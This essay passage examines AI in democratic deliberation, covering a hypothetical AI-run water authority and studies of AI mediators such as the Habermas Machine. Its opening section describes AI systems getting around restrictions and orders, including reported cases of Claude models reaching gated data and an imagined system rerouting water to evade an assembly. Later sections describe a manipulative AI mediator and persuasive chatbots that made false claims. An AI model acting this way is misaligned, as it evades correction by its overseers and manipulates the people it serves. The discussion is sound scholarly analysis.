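Livermore also thinks that even an elected government should meet resistance from officials who object, delay and argue back. He uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, for algorithms that support human institutions of this kind, and calls government without such institutions "algoarchy". Isolated workers who click "approve" all day would not prevent algoarchy. An algorithm, he writes, "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". If so, better design makes the problem worse, because a water authority that responds instantly to new weights is also easier for whoever wins the vote to use against opponents. A new majority could cut off the eel fishers overnight without having to persuade any engineers.

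Leaving ends open to revision is equally unsafe if the system does not carry out its orders. With the farms' weight at 0.51, switching from the winning plan to the one that cuts only the farms lowers the score from 72.0 to 70.9. A system built only to maximize that score would score higher by getting around the assembly's change of mind than by accepting it. Its designers have to make it accept correction as well as pursue the score.

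Current models do not always respect limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of its Claude models working around restrictions, for instance to reach data that required a token or a fee. The cases Anthropic identified had minimal real-world impact, and getting around a restriction during a task is different from resisting an order to change the task. But an AI running a water system could get around an assembly's order in much the same way. If the assembly closed the main gate to the farms, the system might send the water down a canal that the order did not mention.

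The region could keep the gates under the manual control of engineers who answer to the assembly and may object publicly before carrying out an order. It could also regularly overrule the system in wet years to test whether it complies, because if it didn't, the region would lose a few units of water instead of a harvest.

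## Experiments in which AI reduced disagreement

An assembly that cannot agree on how much weight to give the farms might ask an AI to help its members agree, instead of asking it to divide the water. If such mediation regularly settled conflicts about ends, it would weaken premise 1, which holds that reason cannot settle some of these conflicts. Researchers have tested AI mediators and AI debating partners on many thousands of people, mostly in Britain and the United States.

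### How the Habermas Machine works

In the best-known of these tests, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system called the Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes terms, so the participants never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Up to five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
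2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each member privately criticizes the winner. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.

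The researchers trained the smaller model on rankings from earlier participants. It gives each draft a score for each member. If A and B are the scores of two drafts, the estimated probability that the member prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, chooses the draft that would beat every other draft head to head (the Condorcet winner) whenever there is one. If three drafts beat one another in a cycle, it in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model writes all the drafts. Every member's predicted ranking counts equally.

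### What happened to the groups

In all, 5,734 British adults took part in 2023, most of them recruited through an online platform. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. Since the human mediators were amateurs, the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional.

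The criticism stage also helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might simply have liked whatever they had worked on longest, so in another experiment some groups received new statements from a version of the machine that was not given their criticisms. Groups still gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that ended unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

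Another 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change, so learning what others thought was not enough to increase it. But views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The machine's group statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" to estimate how much each side's opinions had influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had 29% of the influence on first drafts and 36% on the statements revised after the criticisms. Participants' own views, however, moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority.

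Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. It met for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. Agreement within the groups rose about as much as before. On five questions, opinion across the whole assembly also shifted in one direction.

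| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. The asylum result shows that small groups can converge while the public does not. Unless many people were neutral, the assembly went from a clear majority against easier entry to an almost even split.

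Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts, though a test with so few groups could miss a modest effect. In a 2025 talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" and said deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

### Three ways to disagree less

"AI reduced disagreement" can mean at least three things. Suppose a farmer who wants 70 units for the farms joins a mediated discussion. She might change her mind and come to think that 55 would be fairer. She might still want 70 units but sign a statement that the farms deserve security and the wetland deserves protection. Or she might keep her position and sign nothing, but stop regarding the townspeople as thieves. Only a change of mind about what the river is for would count directly against premise 1.

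The Habermas Machine changed some participants' minds and also produced statements that others endorsed without reporting a change of view. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's after 30.1% of rounds, and reported no change after 60.3%. Yet 66.6% of the time, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least 27% of cases, someone reported no change of view and still preferred the group statement. It may have expressed their opinion better than they had, or added other people's points without contradicting theirs.

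### Changing minds about facts

The clearest evidence that AI can change minds comes from a study of conspiracy theories, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated.

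Earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had mostly failed, and many psychologists thought that believers held on to them to meet emotional needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that the counterarguments had been too general, because two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can respond to the specific evidence each person gives. After people discussed their theory with one, their belief in it fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues issued corrected data that reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but did not change these conclusions.

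Later experiments had similar results. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* found, in 955 participants, that the conversations were equally effective whether the model appeared as an AI or as a human expert. The arguments therefore seem to matter more than special trust in machines. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, confidence in these beliefs fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and 12% of believers became sceptics. Confidence rose slightly in the control group.

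An agonist can accept these findings, because whether somebody rigged an election is a factual question, like whether the canal leaks. But a factual dispute can look like a clash of values. If farmers believe that the city secretly diverts water at night, a patient conversation about meter readings might end the quarrel.

### Persuasion on political questions

In the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person had a smaller effect.

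The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods which made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Models persuaded best when they filled their messages with information, and when pushed to include more, they got more of it wrong.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by up to about 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, not all of it accurate. In all three countries, those that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

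A choice between candidates usually involves ends as well as facts, so these results bear more directly on premise 1 than the work on conspiracy theories does. But the researchers did not separate the two. A voter who moves towards a candidate after hearing about inflation may have formed a new belief about inflation and kept the same priorities. If that belief is false, the disagreement has shrunk because of an error and may return when somebody corrects it.

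Persuasion also does not always reduce disagreement. If a chatbot convinced everyone along the river that the farms should get 10 more units than they had thought, the farmers and the townspeople would remain as far apart as before. If people talked only to their own party's chatbot, supporters of different parties would probably move further apart.

An AI can also change opinions without supplying any arguments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot only asked people to explain the reasons for their own views. Participants' positions became less extreme, apparently because they had thought more about other perspectives and not because their arguments had improved. The chatbot introduced no new information, so neither false claims nor corrections can explain the change. However, holding a less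 extreme position is very different from agreeing with an opponent.

### Agreeing on words and agreeing on shares

People who disagree can often accept the same text if it is general enough. Many would sign "The region values its farms, its households and its wetland", but that statement is too general to help anyone decide how to set a sluice gate. A group statement can also be more exact. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that it may record both what the members agree on and where they still differ, and cites Mouffe on legitimate differences. Such a statement could help the river region draw up the options for a vote. The disagreement would remain, so a high rate of endorsement does not by itself show that anyone has changed their mind.

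Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) came across this problem by accident in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and wrote a policy on AI safety. Every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents had already agreed. The researchers then asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. The results varied more, and some of the people represented were at greater risk of losing out.

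In nearly 6,000 of these simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. A farmer who told her agent to be stubborn could therefore shift the final budget towards her own preferences without changing anyone's mind. Simulated people may give way more easily than real ones, so the ease of the first agreements is weak evidence of how often human groups would agree.

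In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide a fixed budget among charities, with a real donation of $7,200 at stake overall. Each group discussed three charities for five minutes, then each member privately proposed a division. In the larger of the two experiments, some discussions had no facilitator, some had an AI that summarized, and some had an AI that asked questions when, for example, a group settled too quickly.

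The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. A typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 after the first discussion, so there was little room for an increase. The rules also encouraged agreement, because groups that agreed more had a larger say in the final donation. This gave people who cared intensely about one charity a reason to give way that farmers facing a drought would not have.

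However, the facilitators changed what some groups chose, which a measure of agreement alone would not have detected. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the AI asked questions and 3.8 points less when it summarized. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but a shift this large is unlikely to be chance. Judging from the transcripts, the facilitators appear to have made unusual proposals seem more established by repeating them.

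Participants also preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the transcripts showed that quieter members spoke for no larger a share of the time than before. Researchers who want to know whether mediation worked therefore have to measure what people decided and who spoke, as well as ask participants how the discussion felt.

### Less hostility, same positions

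The third effect is that people treat their opponents better without moving closer to their views. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun laws chatted online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model. Before some of that person's messages were sent, the assistant suggested three rephrasings. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's right to hold it, and the third was simply more polite. Senders could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two-thirds of them.

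The experiment involved 1,574 people. Those whose partners received at least one suggestion rated their conversations 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to grant opponents the same right to express and advocate their views that one claims for oneself. This gain was about 6 points in conversations that ran to full length, though fewer than half the participants had a conversation that long. The assistant did not change participants' views on guns any more than ordinary chats did.

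Democratic reciprocity is very close to what Mouffe requires of an adversary. The experiment therefore gives agonists an example of AI that makes people better opponents without reducing their conflict. But Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect when they contacted the participants again nearly three months later.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues predicted that the conversation would matter most when the chatbot defied expectations, as when a Republican chatbot agreed with a Democrat.

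| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarization, in points |
|---|---|
| Opposing party, agrees | −5.3 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 |
| Opposing party, disagrees | −3.0 |

Each figure is relative to people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. The last result is doubtful because it disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly recognized the chatbot's position. In the first two, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants made them warmer towards that party, while one from their own party that disagreed mostly made them cooler towards their own. A region could therefore become less polarized by this measure because people had cooled towards their own party, without necessarily becoming friendlier to the other.

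Participants' own positions hardly moved. At least a month later, the differences in hostility had disappeared. What people learned is also debatable, because the agreeable Republican was invented, and a single invented example is poor evidence about real Republicans.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, usually with an AI on the other side. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays alone. People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the opposing position than the essay writers did. Their hostility also seemed to fall further, but that difference could be due to chance. When people had to argue against their own view, having an AI partner did not help reduce either disagreement or hostility.

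The AI had no general advantage over an essay across the conditions. People who defended their own view against the AI were also less supportive of democratic norms afterwards than those who defended theirs in an essay. This fits the research on affective polarization described earlier, in which warmer feelings towards opponents did not reliably increase support for democratic rules.

### From the laboratory to the river

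Governments and civic groups have begun to use related tools outside experiments. Anthis and colleagues mention that Washington, D.C.'s technology office used a platform called Deliberation.io in 2025. Enríquez and colleagues describe a test on another platform, adhocracy+, in which AI comment recommendations increased users' participation and improved their opinion of the discussion. Neither example shows that disagreement fell. Enríquez and colleagues strongly favour such tools, but conclude that the evidence shows they can work in carefully designed settings, not that they already work reliably in general use.

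The experiments differ from a fight over a river in several ways. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions at the end of the session, so nobody knows whether the 8-point gain lasted. They also vetted their questions to avoid offensive exchanges, which probably removed some of the most bitter disputes. The group statements had no effect on policy, so participants gave up little by moving towards a compromise. The charity experiment did use real money, but the participants were giving away somebody else's money.

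Stronger models might do better than those tested, since the Habermas Machine ran on a model from 2022 and current systems are far more capable. But capability alone may not be enough. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained model outperformed a larger, newer one that had only received instructions.

The most important gap is that an agree-or-disagree rating cannot show whether people's disagreement shrank over ends or over facts. People who disagree about prison numbers may disagree about whether prison prevents crime, about how much punishment criminals deserve, or both. The best evidence against a strong reading of premise 1 is that views converged when people worked on a group statement but not when they only read each other's opinions. The machine did no research and checked no facts, so new information is an unlikely explanation. Some participants may have revised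 their priorities, while others may have only adjusted their answers to match a text they had just helped write.

Even on the generous interpretation, more than 60% of the groups in the set described above were still not unanimous after mediation. This is consistent with premise 1, which is only that reason cannot settle *some* conflicts about ends. It does not prove the premise, because an hour is a short time to settle a disagreement.

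The river region could run a better test. It could first get the farmers, the townspeople and the conservationists to accept the same figures for rainfall, crops and birds, and then ask each person how much weight the farms, the city and the wetland should have. Half of them would go through AI mediation, and half would only read each other's answers. The region would then divide the water according to the average of everyone's final weights, so that the answers had real consequences, and ask everyone again after the harvest. If the mediated group's weights had converged and stayed close, agonists would have to give up premise 1 for conflicts like this one. If its members had signed a common statement but kept their old weights, they would probably quarrel again in the next drought.

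## When reducing disagreement is legitimate

If an AI mediator did make the region's weights converge, an agonist could still object that it had taken a political conflict away from the people who were having it, though defenders of mediation have a short reply.

1. Some disagreements rest on a factual error, on a false picture of opponents, or on failure to notice a compromise that both sides would prefer.
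2. Removing such a disagreement by giving people good reasons wrongs nobody.
3. A well-designed AI could give people those reasons.
4. So an AI can reduce disagreement without depoliticizing anything.

The conclusion is supposed to follow because none of the disagreements in step 1 is about ends.

### Kinds of disagreement

Some farmers might oppose any cut to their water because they believe the leaking canal loses 15 units, so repairing it would make almost all of the cut unnecessary. If an engineer measures a loss of 3 units, they lose that reason for opposing a cut. But correcting an error can also deepen a dispute. Farmers and townspeople who were both counting on the repair now have 12 fewer units to share than they thought.

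People can also be wrong about each other. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are. One result is a "subversion dilemma", in which people who value democracy abandon its rules because they expect the other side to do so first. Both sides along the river might be willing to respect the result of a hearing, but if each expects the other to open the sluice gates at night, each has a reason to open them first. Accurate charts of what people think can help. In one experiment Enríquez and colleagues describe, such charts increased agreement across parties and people's willingness to act together.

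An equal cut, which gives the farms 50 units of water and the wetland 25, can miss a compromise that benefits both. Suppose each receives half its water in spring and half in summer. Because of nesting birds, a spring unit is worth three times as much to the wetland as a summer unit, while a summer unit is worth three times as much to the farms' crops as a spring unit. If the less useful unit counts as 1, the wetland's benefit is 12.5 × 3 + 12.5 × 1 = 50 and the farms' is 25 × 1 + 25 × 3 = 100. If the farms then give the wetland 5 spring units in return for 5 summer units, the wetland's benefit rises to 17.5 × 3 + 7.5 × 1 = 60 and the farms' to 20 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 110, without either side changing its view of what the river is for.

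They can keep swapping until the wetland has no summer water left to trade. After that, the farms can gain only if someone else loses, and the dispute about ends returns. The swap may also have hurt the eel fishers if eels need summer water in the wetland. So step 2 is true only if "nobody" includes people outside the discussion.

When the errors are corrected and no swaps remain, the farmers may still want 70 units and the conservationists 35. An AI could ask each of them why. A farmer might realize that she cares more about passing on the farm than about this year's harvest, and accept less water. Mouffe can allow for this, since she thinks people sometimes convert to an opponent's view. But correcting errors doesn't guarantee such a change, and the four-step argument doesn't imply that one will happen.

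### Which step an agonist can reject

Agonists cannot easily reject step 1, because Mouffe herself concedes that many conflicts are not antagonistic. An agonist who rejected step 2, and treated even a meter reading as an expression of dominance, could not complain about false readings. Perfectionists could object that people get worse at finding their own errors when others correct them. This is a real drawback, but it also arises when a helpful neighbour does the correcting.

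Step 3 is a better target. Before an AI can remove errors, someone has to separate them from conflicts about ends, and people may disagree about how to do that. When a farmer says that the wetland wastes water, she may mean that too much of it evaporates, or that birds are a poor use for it. A system that always assumed the factual meaning would reply with evaporation figures and treat the matter as closed. It would depoliticize the river even if all its statements were true. It could avoid this by asking the farmer what she meant and accepting her answer.

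An agonist can therefore accept the conclusion, which is only that reducing disagreement can be legitimate. Mouffe would have to stop treating agreement as suspicious in itself, but she could still ask how people reached it.

### Two AIs and one agreement

Suppose a river town of 1,000 adults is divided over how to cut water use. Half want an equal cut for all users, and half want to cut only the farms' use. An AI talks privately with every resident for a month, after which 900 of them sign an agreement for an equal cut. This could happen in two ways.

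In one version, a candid AI shows people the canal measurements and an accurate survey of their neighbours' views. It points out the seasonal swap and answers questions even when the answers make agreement less likely.

In the other, an exploitative AI has learned each resident's weaknesses. It never lies, but it mentions an extreme proposal first so that an equal cut looks moderate, and it repeats a convenient figure until it feels familiar. It contacts people when they are tired, and it tells a lonely man, truthfully, that most of his street has already signed.

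Both versions end with the same signatures and the same shares of water, so anyone who judges mediation only by how much agreement it produces must rate the two AIs equally. But the agreement the candid AI secures depends on the merits of the plan, while the exploitative AI could have collected 900 signatures for almost any plan.

That affects what an outsider can learn from the signatures. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the plan suits the residents by their own standards. The candid AI wins agreement to 90% of suitable plans and 20% of unsuitable ones. When she hears that the town has agreed, she should raise her estimate to

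(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

The exploitative AI wins agreement to 90% of plans of either kind, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

The residents have a complaint even if the plan suits them, because the exploitative AI bypassed their judgment. Telling them about its methods in advance would not necessarily fix this because, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, a system can be fully transparent about how it works and still manipulate people.

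Mouffe wants politics to engage people's passions, so she cannot condemn the exploitative AI merely for using something other than reasons. A speaker at a farmers' rally also works on people's feelings, but everybody there knows which side the speaker is on, and the city's party can hold its own rally the next day. Agonists can object to the exploitative AI without giving up their view of passion, because it hides its aim and tells each person something different in private, so no adversary can answer it.

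### Five conditions

Avoiding manipulation is not enough. The candid AI's agreement would also lose legitimacy if the town changed certain other features of the process.

- *Truthful means.* True sentences can mislead, as the exploitative AI shows. A mediator must not hide relevant facts, choose facts for their effect on agreement, or work on weaknesses that people would want to correct.
- *Control of the agenda.* Suppose the council forbids the candid AI to discuss the old irrigation rights. Residents may reason well about this year's shares and never reach the question that matters most to them.
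- *Freedom to refuse.* Suppose the council repairs the water pipes only in streets where everyone signs. People now have a reason to sign that has nothing to do with the plan.
- *A record of dissent.* Suppose the council announces that "the town has agreed" and deletes the objections of the 100 who refused. Newcomers will take the plan for common sense, and the objectors will have to start again.
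- *The power to reopen the decision.* Suppose the agreement lasts thirty years. It will bind people who are now children, and the town will be stuck with it even if the canal survey turns out to be wrong.

Each condition needs limits. One person's refusal should not block a decision, for the same reason that talks need a deadline, so a failed agreement should lead to a vote. People are also less free to refuse if they cannot wait, such as an eel fisher who needs compensation before winter. A record of dissent could expose objectors to their neighbours' anger, so it should normally give numbers and reasons without names. If a town has only one eel fisher, her reasons will identify her, so she should decide whether to publish them.

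The town also needs a rule for adding questions to the agenda, since the discussion may never end if anyone can add anything. It might require 50 signatures, but that would shut out a group of 30. No threshold is neutral, so the power to reopen should cover the rules of the process as well as the division of water.

Truthfulness is the hardest condition to check, because the AI holds 1,000 private conversations. The town could publish them with personal details removed and let the farmers' union and the conservationists look for slanted selections of facts. It could also run a trial in which each volunteer hears the AI argue for one of the two plans, chosen at random, and knows beforehand that it could be either. If nearly all of them sign whichever plan the AI recommends, their agreement depends on the AI and not on the plan.

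Deliberative democrats and agonists can both accept these conditions, though for different reasons. A follower of Habermas wants to be able to tell whether good reasons produced the agreement, while Mouffe wants the losing side to be able to contest the issue again.

### Applying the conditions to the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from people's private opinions, meets the conditions only in part.

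| Condition | What happened in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Truthful means | Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but the system checked no facts |
| Control of the agenda | A language model generated questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers vetted them |
| Freedom to refuse | Members could give a statement a low rating, but a group could not declare that it had failed to agree |
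| Record of dissent | A statement could describe disagreements, but did not have to |
| Power to reopen | The statements bound nobody, but the process ended after one revision |

These gaps did little harm in an experiment. Critics are worried about what such a system would do to public decisions.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the machine requires agreement, whereas Habermas does not. Habermas thinks that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. But they may fail to agree, and any decision they reach remains open to challenge. The machine always produces a group statement, so it has no way to report that the members' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never answer one another's arguments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*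 (2026) summarizes a similar argument by Volpe, that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

These are deliberative criticisms, which apply Habermas's own standards to the machine. Someone who believes that every political question has a rational answer could still make them.

The machine's designers, Tessler and colleagues, anticipated part of this. They say that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". Citing Mouffe, they acknowledge that different views may persist. They also suggest that separating participants reduces social pressure and unequal contributions, but grant that it may deprive people of the chance to build relationships.

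Palomo Hernández is right about the machine's output but overstates what it did to the participants. Nobody had to endorse a statement, and most groups were still not unanimous at the end. He also says the machine's final statement is closed to further debate, whereas Tessler and colleagues want any real use of the machine to be part of a larger deliberative process. The fault in the output looks fixable. If fewer than four members in a group of five endorsed the best draft, the machine could publish two statements, with the number of people who support each. *Habermolt* (2026) describes other designs that preserve disagreement. The platform Pol.is maps clusters of opinion, and Fish and colleagues have worked out how to choose a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally.

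Who sets the agenda is a more serious problem. Palomo Hernández cites the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that members of a democracy must decide for themselves what to discuss. The researchers' example questions included one about horoscopes and one about whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, a word that suggests those taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that choosing questions is not strictly part of the machine, since a group could bring its own.

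A subtler version of this criticism does need an agonist premise. The researchers looked for "potentially divisive" questions, and Palomo Hernández objects that this method overlooks matters that people already agree on but could reopen. In the river region, it would find the drought shares but miss the irrigation rights that everyone takes for granted. The omission is worrying only if, as Mouffe holds, an undisputed arrangement may be a hegemony.

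### Whether people trust the machine too much

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who think AI-written statements are inherently fair may examine them less critically. The system would then become a "consensus machine" instead of a tool for deliberation. He also complains that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. He thinks people learn what others value partly through the friction of dealing with them directly.

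Defenders can reply that participants did criticize the statements and preferred the versions that took account of their criticisms. In the research on conspiracy theories, an AI was also no more persuasive when identified as an AI than when it posed as a human expert. Neither reply settles the matter. The researchers asked for the criticisms, and a busy citizen might not volunteer any. A better test would show people the same statement, tell half of them that a person wrote it, and compare how many faults each half finds. Sætra asks for this kind of research.

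Sætra's concerns are deliberative too, because he wants people to think harder and respect each other more. He treats false neutrality as a danger that alert readers might avoid, but for an agonist like Mouffe, no statement about who gets the water could be neutral, however carefully people read it.

### Technical fixes

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to the whole project of repairing deliberation with technology. They observed a European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023. The organizers gave participants virtual-reality goggles and built a virtual European Commission, but the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel's recommendations were friendly to business. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think such gadgets distract from a deeper fault in citizens' panels, which treat people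 as separate individuals and leave out conflict. They want an agonistic public sphere in which parties, trade unions and social movements do the arguing. They also distrust Google, which owns the laboratory that built the Habermas Machine.

This criticism depends on agonist premises, or at least on the view that democracy is mainly a contest between organized groups. Enríquez and colleagues answer from a different view of democracy. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, while AI could help thousands of people reflect and compare opinions at little extra cost. They add that the real alternative is often a social media platform designed to hold people's attention.

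However, adding participants would not restore the power that people get from acting together. A farmer who refuses a water agreement alone can achieve very little, but a union that refuses on behalf of 300 farms can force new talks. An AI that settled with each farmer privately would weaken the union even if it treated every farmer fairly. People should therefore be free to refuse together as well as individually. For example, the union could take the draft agreement to a meeting before any of its members signed.

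### Is seeking agreement a political choice?

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers (2026) argues that optimizing for agreement is a political act. She starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, can conflict irreconcilably. Democracy manages such conflicts by giving the losers standing to challenge decisions later. A system that seeks consensus has already decided that agreement is the goal, and people disadvantaged by its code have no such standing. Publishing the code does not help, because people could read its value choices but still not contest them. Wichers thinks no better objective or training could solve this.

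Her argument depends on premise 1 of the agonist case, that reason cannot settle some conflicts about ends, but not on Mouffe's theory of hegemony. She is right that seeking agreement is a political choice, but so is holding a vote, or leaving a question open while the upstream farms keep their 70 units. A political choice can be legitimate if the people it affects make it and can reverse it. A town can ask an AI to look for common ground in May, then vote in June on the result and the alternatives, without deciding that agreement is the purpose of democracy.

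Wichers more usefully distinguishes tools that feed into democratic conflict from tools that replace it. Her example of the first kind is a chatbot that the new Japanese party Team Mirai used before a lower house election in 2026. It answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Most voters were worried about prices, but a sizeable minority doubted the other parties' plans to cut the consumption tax, partly because the tax funds social programmes. Team Mirai chose to represent the doubters and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote. The chatbot revealed a disagreement that other parties were neglecting, and voters judged how Team Mirai responded to it. However, the chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms, so citizens did not fully control its agenda.

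Wichers places the Habermas Machine among the tools that replace conflict, but whether it belongs there seems to depend largely on how people use it. If a council adopted the group statement as policy, the machine would replace the argument. If the statement became one option on a ballot, people would have something new to argue about.

Enríquez and colleagues instead distinguish AI that *discovers* agreement among statements people have written from AI that *generates* a statement of its own. They prefer discovery because generation may replace human deliberation. The distinction is not sharp, since a system that only ranks human statements still determines which ones people see. Wichers notes that Polis highlights statements with support across groups, which makes divisive ones less prominent. But generation carries an extra risk because, according to research that Enríquez and colleagues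 cite, AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views and can change with the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine gave minorities due weight in small groups, but a town would have to check whether this holds in its own discussions.

### From mediator to ruler

If the candid AI meets all five conditions and its agreement works well, residents might propose that it run the river from then on, since it understands what everyone wants and has earned their trust.

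The AI's success as a mediator would not justify this. The agreement was legitimate partly because people could refuse it, whereas a ruler's decisions bind even people who refuse. The 100 residents who did not sign need some other reason to accept the shares. The AI's skill at finding common ground among the other 900 does not give them one, but a vote does, because they had an equal say and can try to win next time.

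The AI might be able to predict how all 1,000 residents would vote, but its prediction would not replace their vote, just as an exit poll does not elect anyone even if it is always right. This fits Innerarity's point about popular authorization.

Combining the two roles would also make mediation harder to trust. An AI that both divided the water and discussed the division with residents could make its work easier by persuading them to want what it had already decided. Residents could not easily tell whether they had agreed with the authority or been steered by it. Even Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI at a distance from formal decisions.

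The town could still use the candid AI to discuss whether to adopt AI rule. If residents learned the relevant facts, set the agenda, recorded their objections and then voted to let an AI divide the water for one season, agonists would have little reason to call the experiment illegitimate. The AI's authority would come from that vote and from the residents' power to end the arrangement, and that authority would be the same if a human mediator had led the discussion.
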